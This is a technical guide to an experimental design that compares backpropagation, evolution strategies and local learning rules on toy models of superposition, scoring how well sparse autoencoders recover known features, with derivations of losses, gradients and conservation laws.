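# How to compare backpropagation, evolution strategies and local learning rules on toy models of superposition

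## What the experiment tests and the parts it is built from

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It is a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks' internals produce their behaviour. Almost every network that researchers have examined this way learned its weights by backpropagation, the standard training method, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight contributed to it. Researchers do not yet know whether a sparse autoencoder would recover a network's features equally well if another procedure had set the weights.

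The experiment trains identical toy networks by backpropagation, evolution strategies and local learning rules, then compares how many known features a sparse autoencoder recovers from each. The networks run on synthetic data, so the experimenter knows all the true features and can count how many the autoencoder missed. This isn't possible in an ordinary network, where the true features are unknown.

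### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. The term is hard to define in general, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing to any of them. Synthetic data avoids this problem because each feature is one coordinate of the input, which is usually zero and whose value and identity the experimenter knows.

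The activity of a hidden layer with m units is a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. In many networks, each feature seems to have its own direction in that space. If feature i has direction W_i and value x_i, the activity is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + …, so a feature with a larger value moves the activity further along its direction.

An m-dimensional space can hold at most m mutually orthogonal directions. A network in superposition represents more than m features by giving them directions that are not all orthogonal. This causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. When features are sparse, meaning rarely active, overlapping features are seldom active together, so representing more features can be worth the interference.

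*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share one dimension in opposite directions, so the hidden activity is the first minus the second. A nonlinear readout can use the positive part of this activity to recover the first feature and the negative part to recover the second. It is right unless both features are active, when they cancel. It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are, so superposition needs both sparsity and a nonlinearity to be useful.

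A neuron, here one hidden unit, is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Superposition is one possible cause of polysemanticity, but not the only one. For example, if two features lie along the axes of a two-unit layer, one per unit, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues also describe "incidental" polysemanticity, in which random starting weights put several features on one unit even though the layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. The experiment scores feature directions because the choice of axes affects what a single neuron responds to but not the angles between those directions.

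### The toy model

The network under study is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. It squeezes n features through m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the input, h the hidden activity, x′ the reconstruction and b a list of biases. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The encoder W is an m-by-n matrix, and its column W_i is the direction of feature i. The weights in this version are tied, meaning the decoder is the transpose of the encoder. An untied version has a separate decoder matrix U. Each x_i is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors between x and x′ over all features, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

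With five features of unequal importance and two hidden units, gradient training gave a different result at each sparsity level. On dense data, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The length of W_i is near 1 if the network fully represents feature i and near 0 if it has dropped it. Elhage and colleagues also mapped which outcome occurs at which sparsity and importance, but only for networks trained by gradient descent.

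### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder receives samples of h and nothing else. It has no access to x or to W. In the form that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives, rewritten here for the hidden activity h, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec z

The vector z has more entries than h. Each entry is a latent, which has an activation (its value in z) and a decoder direction (its column in W_dec). Training minimises ‖h − h′‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, weighted by λ.

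The penalty is needed because, with so many latents, many sets of directions can reconstruct h, and reconstruction error alone cannot identify the true ones. When only two features are active in a sample, the sparsest reconstruction of h usually uses the directions of those two. A common alternative, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. Both methods descend from sparse coding, a 1990s technique for describing images with few active elements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to networks with billions of parameters by mid-2024, although doubts about what the latents mean have persisted.

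Ideally, each represented feature has one latent that points along W_i and fires when x_i is nonzero. The autoencoder's task is harder than the toy network's, because the network reconstructs features with a decoder that training has fitted to W, while the autoencoder has to infer the directions from the hidden activations. A network can therefore achieve a low loss even when the autoencoder fails to recover some of its features.

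### Learning rules, and why the question comes up now

A learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights during training. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to lower the loss, and an optimiser uses it to update the weights. An evolution strategy works without computing the gradient. It perturbs the weights at random, scores each perturbed network and moves the weights towards the perturbations that did better. A local rule changes a connection using only the signals at its two ends, sometimes with one further signal broadcast to the whole network. The best-known local rule is Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together.

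For a long time the question mattered little in practice, because backpropagation had no rival on large models. Then Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the parameters of billion-parameter language models with an evolution strategy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) pretrained a small character-level language model without gradients, and by September 2026 *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) covered models of up to 14 billion parameters. Most of this work doesn't yet produce large networks with a different training history, because fine-tuning starts from weights that backpropagation has already shaped. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers, the architecture of today's language models, among the open problems of interpretability. Future AI systems could also differ in their learning rule from the ones on which researchers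 developed their tools.

There is evidence that the learning rule can affect a network's hidden representations. *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* (Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, 2020) trained the same small linear network under a range of rules, including gradient descent, Hebbian and anti-Hebbian learning, to link eight objects to their properties, which form a hierarchy of animals and plants. Many of the rules brought the error to zero, but the hidden activity differed. With a strong Hebbian component, it no longer reflected the hierarchy at all. However, the network had 32 hidden units for eight inputs, which allows more hidden arrangements to solve the task equally well than a bottleneck would.

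Other results suggest that different training methods learn in similar ways. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) found that four alternative rules from the same family all learned along the same patterns of variation in the data as gradient descent, but at different speeds. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), a genetic algorithm and gradient descent learned the structure of a similar dataset in the same order. These findings don't contradict the earlier one, because they concern the map from input to output, whereas Cao and colleagues compared the representations in between, which are also what the autoencoder works on.

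The results of backpropagation can also depend on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on images in which a handwritten digit and a pixel each revealed the label. Networks trained with plain gradient descent relied more on the digit, while those trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, relied more on the pixel. Any report of a difference between backpropagation and another method therefore has to specify which optimiser was used.

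### The learning rule acts only through W

The design relies on the fact that the learning rule can affect recovery only through the trained matrix W. The autoencoder's only input is h = Wx, and the experimenter gives every network the same fixed distribution of x. The biases and, in the untied version, the decoder U influence what W becomes, but the autoencoder never receives them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets up the theory of recovery in the same way, with true features that reach the autoencoder only as a linear mixture.

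The dot products of every pair of feature directions form the n-by-n table WᵀW, with squared lengths on the diagonal and overlaps elsewhere. If two encoders have the same table, one is a rotation or reflection of the other. An autoencoder can compensate by rotating or reflecting its own weights, which leaves its activations and error unchanged, so the best score it could reach is the same for both encoders. Actual runs may differ slightly because popular optimisers such as Adam treat each coordinate separately. Whether neurons are polysemantic therefore doesn't matter here, since a learning rule that aligned features with single units would not improve recovery by that alone.

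That leaves three routes by which a learning rule can help or harm recovery.

The learning rule can change which features the network represents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained a toy model with 32 features of declining importance and 8 hidden units at 95% sparsity. Gradient descent represented 22 features and shrank the directions of the ten least important almost to nothing, so no autoencoder can find those ten. A rule that represented only 12 features would make recovery easier, and the autoencoder might find all 12. That result would look better than gradient descent's if the score counted only represented features, but worse if it counted all 32.

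It can change how long the directions are. Suppose one feature is active, nothing overlaps with it, and the matching decoder direction has length 1. The feature's contribution to h has size a = x_i‖W_i‖. The activation z that minimises (a − z)² + λz is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. Halving the length of W_i therefore doubles the value that x_i must reach before the latent fires. In an untied network the length can be arbitrary, because doubling W and halving U leaves the output unchanged, but this rescaling still changes the effect of a fixed λ on the autoencoder.

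The learning rule can also change how much the directions overlap. This overlap is called coherence and is measured by the cosines between directions. Some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues cite, implies that among 32 directions in 8 dimensions, at least one pair has a cosine of 0.31 or more in absolute value. Learning rules can differ in how far their largest overlap exceeds this minimum, and in which features they give similar directions. If two directions nearly coincide, one latent with a direction between them can represent both features. The arrangement of all the directions also matters, not just the overlap between pairs. For example, three directions of equal length, 120 degrees apart in a plane, sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active gives the same h as an input with no active features, and no decoder can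 tell the two apart.

The routes are not independent, since dropping a feature makes room for the rest. But the experimenter can measure all three from W before training an autoencoder. If recovery differs between learning rules, these measurements may help explain why.

### The design in outline

1. **Data.** Generate sparse inputs with n known features, from the same distribution for every network.
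2. **Network.** Use the toy model with the same n, m and loss throughout, and settle in advance how long a direction must be for a feature to count as represented.
3. **Arms.** Train one group of networks, or arm, with each learning rule: backpropagation, an evolution strategy and one or more local rules. Repeat each from several random starting points.
4. **Autoencoders.** Train sparse autoencoders on the hidden activity of every network, with the same procedure for choosing their settings.
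5. **Scores.** Match latents to the known features, and score the match both in direction and in firing.
6. **Controls.** Put networks with random weights through the same steps. Save each trained network's weights when its test loss first reaches a value that all arms attain, so as to compare networks that do the task equally well.
7. **Analysis.** Estimate the differences between arms, with the network as the unit of comparison, and check whether the number, length and overlap of the feature directions account for them.

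The experiment includes random networks because a network can score reasonably well without having learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes this problem.

### What has been run so far

As of early December 2026 there appears to be no published study that runs the whole comparison. Searches turn up its parts.

The nearest prior experiment is Bal's, which has the toy model, both kinds of autoencoder and scores against known features, but trains every network by gradient descent. It therefore provides a reference point for the backpropagation arm. A TopK autoencoder with k = 4 recovered all 22 represented features, counting a cosine of at least 0.90 as a match, while one with k = 13 recovered 11%. Since one autoencoder setting can change the score that much under the same learning rule, a modest difference between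 arms is weak evidence about the learning rules until a fair range of settings has been tested on each arm.

Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, compared learning rules, but on image classifiers whose true features are not known. He trained identical networks by backpropagation and three biologically inspired rules, added an untrained control, and compared their activity with human brain scans. Backpropagation still trained the final layers in two of the three alternatives. Test accuracy ranged from 39% to 75% across the trained networks, so differences between the rules are hard to separate from differences in how well each network had learned its task. According to a revision note to the paper, the headline result, that the untrained network matched early visual cortex better than the one trained by backpropagation,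 did not hold up under other reasonable analyses.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of networks that draw the same pictures. One set came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search in which each network draws a single picture, and the other was trained by gradient descent to match those pictures. The evolved networks had tidy, reusable internal parts, and the networks trained by gradient descent mostly did not. The paper uses no sparse autoencoders, and Picbreeder's search, unlike an evolution strategy, has no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce untidy networks too when they pursue one fixed objective, as every arm of the toy experiment does.

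*Hebbian Sparse Autoencoder* (Kurdiukov and Razzhigaev, 2025) is less similar to this experiment than it sounds. It used a local rule to train an autoencoder on token embeddings from a small language model, but did not compare rules for training the language model itself. The autoencoder reconstructed the embeddings less accurately than one trained by backpropagation. According to Satary Dizaji's poster, *Exploring the Inner Workings and Internal Representations of Predictive Coding Networks*, it is still unknown how the internal representations of networks trained by predictive coding, one of the local alternatives, compare with those of ordinary networks. The poster presents a plan to examine them but no results.

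## Choosing the data and the network

Every arm of the experiment uses the same data and the same network, so both have to suit learning rules that need very different signals. The network is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, written here so that the decoder can be a separate matrix:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Uh + b)

U has one row for each feature and equals Wᵀ if the weights are tied. The loss is the squared error ‖x′ − x‖², summed over features and averaged over inputs.

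The running example has 32 features and 8 hidden units. Each feature is active with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and an active feature takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. All features are equally important. An input has 1.6 active features on average. About 19% of inputs have none, 33% have one and 48% have two or more, so active features often interfere with each other. Bal used the same sizes and sparsity, but gave the features unequal importance.

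### Reference losses

A loss value is hard to interpret without reference losses from simple strategies. Each feature has mean 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025 and mean square 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.01667, so its variance is 0.01667 − 0.025² ≈ 0.01604. The reference losses can be calculated from these numbers.

| Strategy | Loss |
|---|---|
| Output zero for every feature | 0.533 |
| Output the mean of every feature | 0.513 |
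| Represent 8 features exactly, output the mean of the other 24 | 0.385 |
| Represent 16 features as 8 opposite pairs, output the mean of the other 16 | 0.263 |

The third value is also the best that any affine reconstruction through 8 dimensions can reach. The features are independent and have equal variance, so 24 variances of 0.01604 remain whichever 8 dimensions the reconstruction keeps.

A loss below 0.385 is evidence of superposition. If at most 8 columns of W were nonzero, the hidden activity would carry no information about at least 24 of the features. The network could do no better than output the means of those features, which would give a loss of at least 0.385. A lower loss therefore requires at least nine nonzero columns, and nine nonzero directions in 8 dimensions can't all be orthogonal. A loss below 0.385 doesn't show that the network represents any particular feature well,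 because many short, overlapping directions can also bring the loss slightly below that value. Sampling error also matters for losses close to 0.385, since the standard error is about 0.0014 with 100,000 fresh test inputs.

The last row of the table uses the opposite pairs described earlier. With zero biases, a pair's outputs are wrong only when both features are active. Each output is then off by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6. The pair's expected squared error is therefore 0.05² × 2 × 1/6 ≈ 0.0008, compared with 0.0160 for dropping one of the two features.

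### What backpropagation does with such data

For a general activation probability p, the opposite pair has a loss of p²/3 and dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. The pair therefore has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7. Elhage and colleagues mapped this boundary by experiment. They varied the sparsity, along with the importance of the second feature, which ranged from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and trained ten networks at each point. The second feature ended up dropped, in superposition, or represented alone in the hidden unit. The borders between these outcomes were sharp and largely matched those calculated by comparing the losses of the three solutions. Three features in two hidden units gave a similar diagram.

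With more features the arrangements become geometric. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes any negative interference it causes in other outputs, so directions more than 90 degrees apart cost nothing. Training then acts much like a set of charges repelling each other on a sphere. To describe the result, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

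Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and two features that point in opposite directions score 1/2 each. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the scores clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism.

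The measure does not reflect the overall length of the feature directions. Shrinking all of W by a factor of 100 leaves every score unchanged, and a feature with a direction of length 0.01 still scores 1 if that direction is orthogonal to all the others. Bal points out this problem but makes it worse by printing the formula with W_i unnormalized in the denominator. In that version, a nearly dropped feature can score 1 even if other features already fill the space.

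This affects how to read Bal's main table. Bal trained networks with 20 hidden units, equal importance and three random seeds per setting, and classed a feature as dedicated if it scored above 0.9. These are the shares of dedicated features:

| Sparsity | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
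| 0.8 to 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Forty features can't each have their own dimension in a 20-dimensional space, so the top row makes sense only if dropped features were counted as dedicated, as they would be under the printed formula. The zeros are more trustworthy, because a feature with length 1 and its own dimension scores 1 under either version of the formula. The running example has the middle column's feature ratio and a sparsity of 0.95, so backpropagation should leave none of its features with a dedicated dimension.

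Bal also reports a separate regime of "diffuse sharing" at 160 features and 99% sparsity, where every feature had a squared length of about 1.40 but a score of only 0.08. Multiplying the two converts the score to the original definition and gives 0.11. An even split of 20 dimensions among 160 features would give 0.125, so this looks like ordinary, fairly even packing. A comparison needs to report the lengths alongside the scores, whichever formula it uses. Bal counts a feature as dropped when its squared length is below 0.1, which is a reasonable threshold to fix in advance.

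### From partial to full representation

How many of the 32 features should backpropagation represent? Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied this question in much larger toy models with equal importance. They counted represented features with the participation ratio, where s_i is the length of W_i:

r = (Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴

If k directions have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k. Computing r requires no threshold, which is useful if a learning rule produces a continuous spread of lengths.

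With 10,000 features, 50 of them active on average, narrow networks gave some features directions of substantial length and the rest directions close to zero, even though all features were statistically identical. As the width grew, more features had directions of substantial length, until all of them did. Even the narrow networks were in superposition, with r always above the number of hidden units.

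The explanation is a comparison of two costs. Dropping a feature costs its variance, whatever the width. Representing it adds interference, which falls as the number of hidden units grows. The addition of one feature also increases the interference for all the others, which doubles the width at which full representation pays off. For values that are uniform from zero upwards, the theory of Guo and colleagues puts this critical width at

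m* ≈ E ln(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features. Below m*, the loss depends only weakly on the width, and above it the loss falls roughly as 1/m.

In the running example E is 1.6, so m* is 1.6 × ln 20, or about 4.8. With 8 hidden units, backpropagation should represent all 32 features. However, the theory assumes a larger E than this, and the formula is only approximate even at full scale. With 50 active features it gives 265, while Guo and colleagues treat widths from 350 upwards as representing all features. The same relative error in the running example would put the critical width at 6.3, still below 8. The corresponding formula for the loss gives about 0.12, well below the 0.263 of the opposite pairs. The first backpropagation runs will replace both estimates with measurements.

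Bal counted 22 represented features in a network where importance fell by 10% from each feature to the next, so that is not the number to expect here.

### The gradients

Writing out the gradient that backpropagation computes shows which parts a local rule would have to replace. For one input, let δ_i = 2(x′_i − x_i) if output i is above zero, and δ_i = 0 otherwise. This is the error signal at output i. Then

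∂L/∂b = δ

∂L/∂U = δhᵀ

∂L/∂W = Uᵀδxᵀ

The table gives the same gradients for single connections.

| Parameter | Gradient | Information from the other layer |
|---|---|---|
| b_i, bias of output i | δ_i | None |
| U_ij, from hidden unit j to output i | δ_i h_j | None |
| W_jk, from input k to hidden unit j | x_k Σ_i U_ij δ_i | The error at every output, and the decoder weights from unit j |

The decoder's gradient is already local if each output unit has access to its target value x_i, but the encoder's gradient is not. A connection from input k to hidden unit j has x_k and h_j at its ends, but its gradient also depends on how unit j affects every output and on the error at each output. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) gives the general form for deep linear networks, in which each layer's gradient contains the weights of all the other layers.

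With tied weights, one matrix has both jobs and its gradient is the sum of two terms:

∂L/∂W = Wδxᵀ + hδᵀ

The first term comes from the encoder and depends on the same distant information as before. The second comes from the decoder and is local only if input k and output k count as the same unit. Tying also assumes that the two sets of connections always have equal weights, which a strictly local rule can't enforce by itself.

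The gradients also explain why some losses are slightly higher than they need to be. When an output is zero, its δ_i is zero, so the gradient can't raise its bias. Guo and colleagues found that the biases of dropped features usually ended up negative for this reason. The network then outputs zero for such a feature instead of the feature's mean, which adds 0.025², or about 0.0006, to the loss. A network that represented 8 features exactly and dropped 24 in this way would have a loss of 0.400 instead of 0.385.

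### Tied or untied weights

Elhage and colleagues tied the weights partly to remove ambiguity about which direction corresponds to a feature. In this experiment, that ambiguity could make learning rules appear to differ even when the networks they train compute the same function.

In a tied network, the output depends on W through the product WᵀW, which determines W except for a rotation or reflection. That rotation or reflection doesn't change the autoencoder's best possible score.

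In an untied network, the output depends on the weights only through the product UW. For any invertible 8-by-8 matrix A, replacing W by AW and U by UA⁻¹ leaves every output and the loss unchanged. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, characterised this freedom for two-layer linear networks and demonstrated it by arranging the hidden activity for a set of inputs into the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. Their full theory excludes bottlenecks, but the substitution works for any hidden layer without a nonlinearity, including this one. Of the 64 degrees of freedom in A, 28 are rotations. The other 36 stretch the hidden space and change lengths and angles.

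Three features in two dimensions show how much this can matter. Put them at 120 degrees to each other:

W_1 = (1, 0), W_2 = (−0.5, 0.866), W_3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

Every pair has a cosine of −0.5. This is an equiangular tight frame, which Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, describe as vectors that are as close to mutually orthogonal as their number allows. Now let A = diag(1, 0.2), which shrinks the second coordinate to a fifth:

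AW_1 = (1, 0), AW_2 = (−0.5, 0.173), AW_3 = (−0.5, −0.173)

The cosine between the second and third directions is now (0.25 − 0.03)/(0.25 + 0.03) ≈ 0.79. They are 38 degrees apart, and an autoencoder could easily represent both with one latent. Their lengths have fallen from 1 to 0.53, and the participation ratio has dropped from 3 to 2.1. The decoder compensates by multiplying its second coordinate by 5, so the loss hasn't changed. An arbitrary choice of A can therefore affect the number, length and overlap of the directions.

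A can't change which combinations of features cancel out, so the three directions above still sum to zero. The product UW also tends to be regular even when the weights are untied. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work with separate encoder and decoder matrices in which the product had equal diagonal entries and small off-diagonal entries, much like WᵀW in a tied network. But this regularity is in UW, and the autoencoder receives only Wx.

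### What gradient descent conserves

The learning rule influences which A a network ends up with. Consider gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and write M for the average of δxᵀ over inputs. The gradients above give

dW/dt = −UᵀM

dU/dt = −MWᵀ

and therefore

d(WWᵀ)/dt = −UᵀMWᵀ − WMᵀU

d(UᵀU)/dt = −WMᵀU − UᵀMWᵀ

The right-hand sides are equal, so the matrix WWᵀ − UᵀU keeps its initial value throughout training. Sabanayagam and Lucey prove this for any differentiable loss of the product. According to *Noether* (2021), earlier work extended the law from fully linear networks to those where only one layer is linear, as the hidden layer is here. The changing bias doesn't affect the result, because the terms cancel for any M.

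If training starts with U = Wᵀ, the conserved matrix is zero and the two layers stay balanced, though they need not remain transposes of each other. Training then cannot reach the stretched solution above, because its WWᵀ is diag(1.5, 0.06) and its UᵀU is diag(1.5, 37.5), so their difference is far from zero. For a given product UW with full rank, balance determines W up to a rotation or reflection.

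*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) studies linear networks with two-by-two weight matrices and finds that the conserved values still allow a one-dimensional family of solutions. These solutions all have the same feature geometry if the network starts balanced, but their feature lengths and angles can differ if it starts unbalanced.

Other learning rules need not obey the law, since its derivation uses the exact gradient of both layers. Common forms of backpropagation break it too. Each finite step adds an imbalance proportional to the square of the step size, as Sabanayagam and Lucey note. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) describes this drift as systematic, towards flatter solutions. For training with momentum, *Keep the Momentum* (2024) derives a different conserved quantity, which involves how fast the weights are changing. Adam doesn't conserve the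 balance in general. Two networks trained by backpropagation with different optimisers can therefore compute the same outputs with different hidden geometries.

Noise in the weights can also favour some factorisations over others. Braun and colleagues show that, in their linear networks, the solutions least sensitive to weight noise have small hidden activity and small decoder weights. An evolution strategy scores perturbed weights, so it might favour such solutions, although nobody appears to have tested this in a network with a bottleneck.

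### A standard factorisation

To compare untied networks without this ambiguity, compute the singular value decomposition of the product,

UW = PSQᵀ

and split the singular values evenly between the layers:

W* = S^½Qᵀ, U* = PS^½

The new pair has the same outputs and is exactly balanced. Braun and colleagues show that this form has the smallest sum of squared weights and is unique up to rotation. Converting to this form restores the 120-degree arrangement in the three-feature case, whatever A was, and returns the original W on a tied network, up to a rotation or reflection. If an output stays at zero for every input, its row of U doesn't affect the loss but does affect the decomposition, so that row should be set to zero first.

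Recovery should be scored with the trained weights W as well as the standard form W*. An interpretability researcher who examines a network works with the activity Wx that training produced, so if a learning rule stretches that activity, the stretching is a real obstacle to recovery. If a gap between arms appears with W and disappears with W*, the rules learned equivalent input-output maps but divided them differently between the layers. If the gap remains with W*, the maps themselves differ.

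The main comparison should use tied weights wherever the learning rule allows it, because they remove the ambiguity and match most published results. If a local rule needs a separate decoder, the whole experiment should be repeated with untied weights, including the backpropagation and evolution arms. Comparing an untied local arm with a tied backpropagation arm would mix the effect of the learning rule with that of the architecture. All networks in the untied version should start from U = Wᵀ, and the autoencoders should run on both Wx and W*x.

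Even with these precautions, networks trained by the same method will differ. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), pairs of encoders trained independently to represent the same sparse features had different tables of dot products, and they resembled each other less as compression increased. The spread among backpropagation runs is the baseline for judging any difference between arms.

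### Equal importance

Importance weights should be equal, even though unequal ones make a neater demonstration. An importance I_i multiplies the squared error of feature i and therefore its δ_i, so it affects backpropagation through the gradient and an evolution strategy through the score of each perturbed network. A Hebbian rule that uses only x and h has no error signal, so the importance weights don't affect its updates. If it kept less important features, the reason would be that it had no information about importance.

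An experimenter who wants some features to take priority can make them active more often. Frequency is a property of the data, so every learning rule is exposed to it. When Guo and colleagues used activation probabilities that fell off as a power law, frequent features were more likely to be represented and had less interference, but representing all the features required a wider network. Equal frequencies are still the better starting point. Independent features are too, because correlations between features also change how they are arranged.

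A drawback of equal importance is that a network may drop any of the identical features, so different seeds may lose different ones. Scores should therefore measure how many features each network represents, not whether two networks represent the same ones.

### The backpropagation arm

The training recipe from Guo and colleagues can serve as a starting point. They used Adam with its default settings for 30,000 steps and drew a new batch of inputs at each step. The learning rate rose to 0.004 over the first 2,000 steps, fell along a cosine curve to 0.0002 by step 20,000 and then stayed there. The columns of W started as random vectors of length 1, and the biases started at zero. Training for 50,000 steps instead made no difference to their results.

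Their batch size equaled the number of features, but that would be too small for the running example. A batch of 32 inputs would contain each feature only 1.6 times on average, whereas a batch of 1,024 would contain it about 51 times. Cutting the number of steps is also risky, because an under-trained network can look as if it were in superposition.

A second group of networks should use plain gradient descent. Sabanayagam and Lucey show that in deep linear networks, gradient descent learns strong components of the data before weak ones, while idealised Muon learns them all at the same rate. The difference between the two groups shows how much of the variation in recovery comes from the optimiser alone, before any comparison with evolution strategies or local rules.

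Small bottlenecks make optimisation harder. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent had trouble moving from one geometric arrangement to another, especially with two hidden units, so they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. That is sensible for finding the best arrangement. This comparison should instead include every run, even those that settle in a worse arrangement, because it aims to show what each rule typically produces.

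Training a few networks with Bal's importance weights, 0.9^i, is a useful check on the pipeline before the main runs. If the pipeline is working, the networks should represent about 22 of the 32 features.

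## Training with evolution strategies

An evolution strategy approximately follows the gradient if it scores enough perturbed networks at each step, so it is more like backpropagation than one might expect from its name. However, it slightly smooths the loss and makes large random errors in estimating the gradient, and both of these differences can affect the feature directions.

### One training step

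Let θ be the vector of all parameters in the untied running example. It has d = 544 entries: 256 from W, 256 from U and 32 biases. (The tied network has 288.) A step goes as follows.

1. Draw a new batch of 1,024 inputs.
2. Draw P random vectors ε_1, …, ε_P, with every entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. For each ε_i, compute the loss of two networks on that batch: L_i⁺ with parameters θ + σε_i, and L_i⁻ with parameters θ − σε_i.
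4. Take the differences L_i⁻ − L_i⁺ and divide them by their root mean square. The resulting score s_i is positive if adding ε_i was better than subtracting it.
5. Replace θ by θ + (α/P) Σ s_i ε_i.
6. Lower the step size α slightly.

Reasonable starting values are P = 256 and σ = 0.02, with α falling linearly from 0.01 to zero over 30,000 steps. The initial α is half of σ, following Qiu and colleagues. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) used the same ratio to train a small image classifier from random weights, with σ = 0.04 and 16 perturbed networks per step. These values will still need tuning for the toy model.

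All the networks in a step share a batch because their losses differ only slightly. At a loss near 0.385, a batch of 1,024 inputs has a sampling error of about 0.014. If the gradient has length 0.1, the two networks in a pair typically differ in loss by only 2 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.004. Sampling error would hide that difference if the networks used separate batches, but most of the error cancels when they share one. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, got slightly better results with a separate batch for every network (97.4% accuracy on handwritten digits against 97.0%). However, they averaged over 10,000 networks per step. Sharing the batch also gives the evolution and backpropagation arms the same amount of data per step.

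The step size α has to fall during training because the normalisation in step 4 removes the gradient's magnitude. With a constant α, steps would stay about equally long even close to a minimum, and the network would keep jittering around it. Both the test loss and the autoencoder should use the unperturbed θ.

### The loss it minimises

On average, the differences between pairs point along the gradient of a smoothed loss:

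L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + σε)]

To see why, write z = θ + σε. Its probability density is proportional to exp(−‖z − θ‖²/2σ²), and θ appears nowhere else in the average. Differentiating the density with respect to θ multiplies it by (z − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Therefore

∇L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + σε) ε]/σ = E[(L(θ + σε) − L(θ − σε)) ε]/2σ

The second equality holds because ε and −ε are equally likely. Averaging the last expression over P pairs gives an unbiased estimate of ∇L_σ. Step 5 reverses the sign of this estimate and rescales its length to get the update.

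A Taylor expansion shows how L_σ differs from L. If H is the matrix of second derivatives, then

L(θ + σε) ≈ L(θ) + σεᵀ∇L + (σ²/2) εᵀHε

The middle term averages to zero and εᵀHε averages to the trace of H, so

L_σ ≈ L + (σ²/2) tr H

The extra term penalises curvature, so an evolution strategy is biased towards the flatter of two minima with the same loss, where random changes to the weights raise the loss less.

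For the untied toy model the trace has a simple form. Call an output "on" if it is above zero, and let U_i be the row of U that feeds output i. Ignoring outputs that sit exactly at the ReLU's corner,

tr H = 2 E[Σ (1 + ‖h‖² + ‖U_i‖²‖x‖²)]

where the sum runs over the outputs that are on. The three terms come from the bias, the decoder and the encoder. If directions have length 1, the bracket averages about 2. With five outputs on for a typical input, smoothing adds about 10σ² to the loss. That is 0.004 at σ = 0.02, but 0.1 at σ = 0.1, nearly as much as the whole loss of about 0.12 predicted for a trained network. A σ of 0.1 would therefore change the problem considerably.

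In a network that treats all features alike, the last two terms of the formula add up to roughly c(‖W‖² + ‖U‖²), with the same constant c for both matrices, so smoothing acts like weak weight decay. Among untied networks with the same product UW, it favours the balanced one, which is the standard factorisation W*, U*. It should also shorten the feature directions somewhat and discourage outputs from being on unnecessarily.

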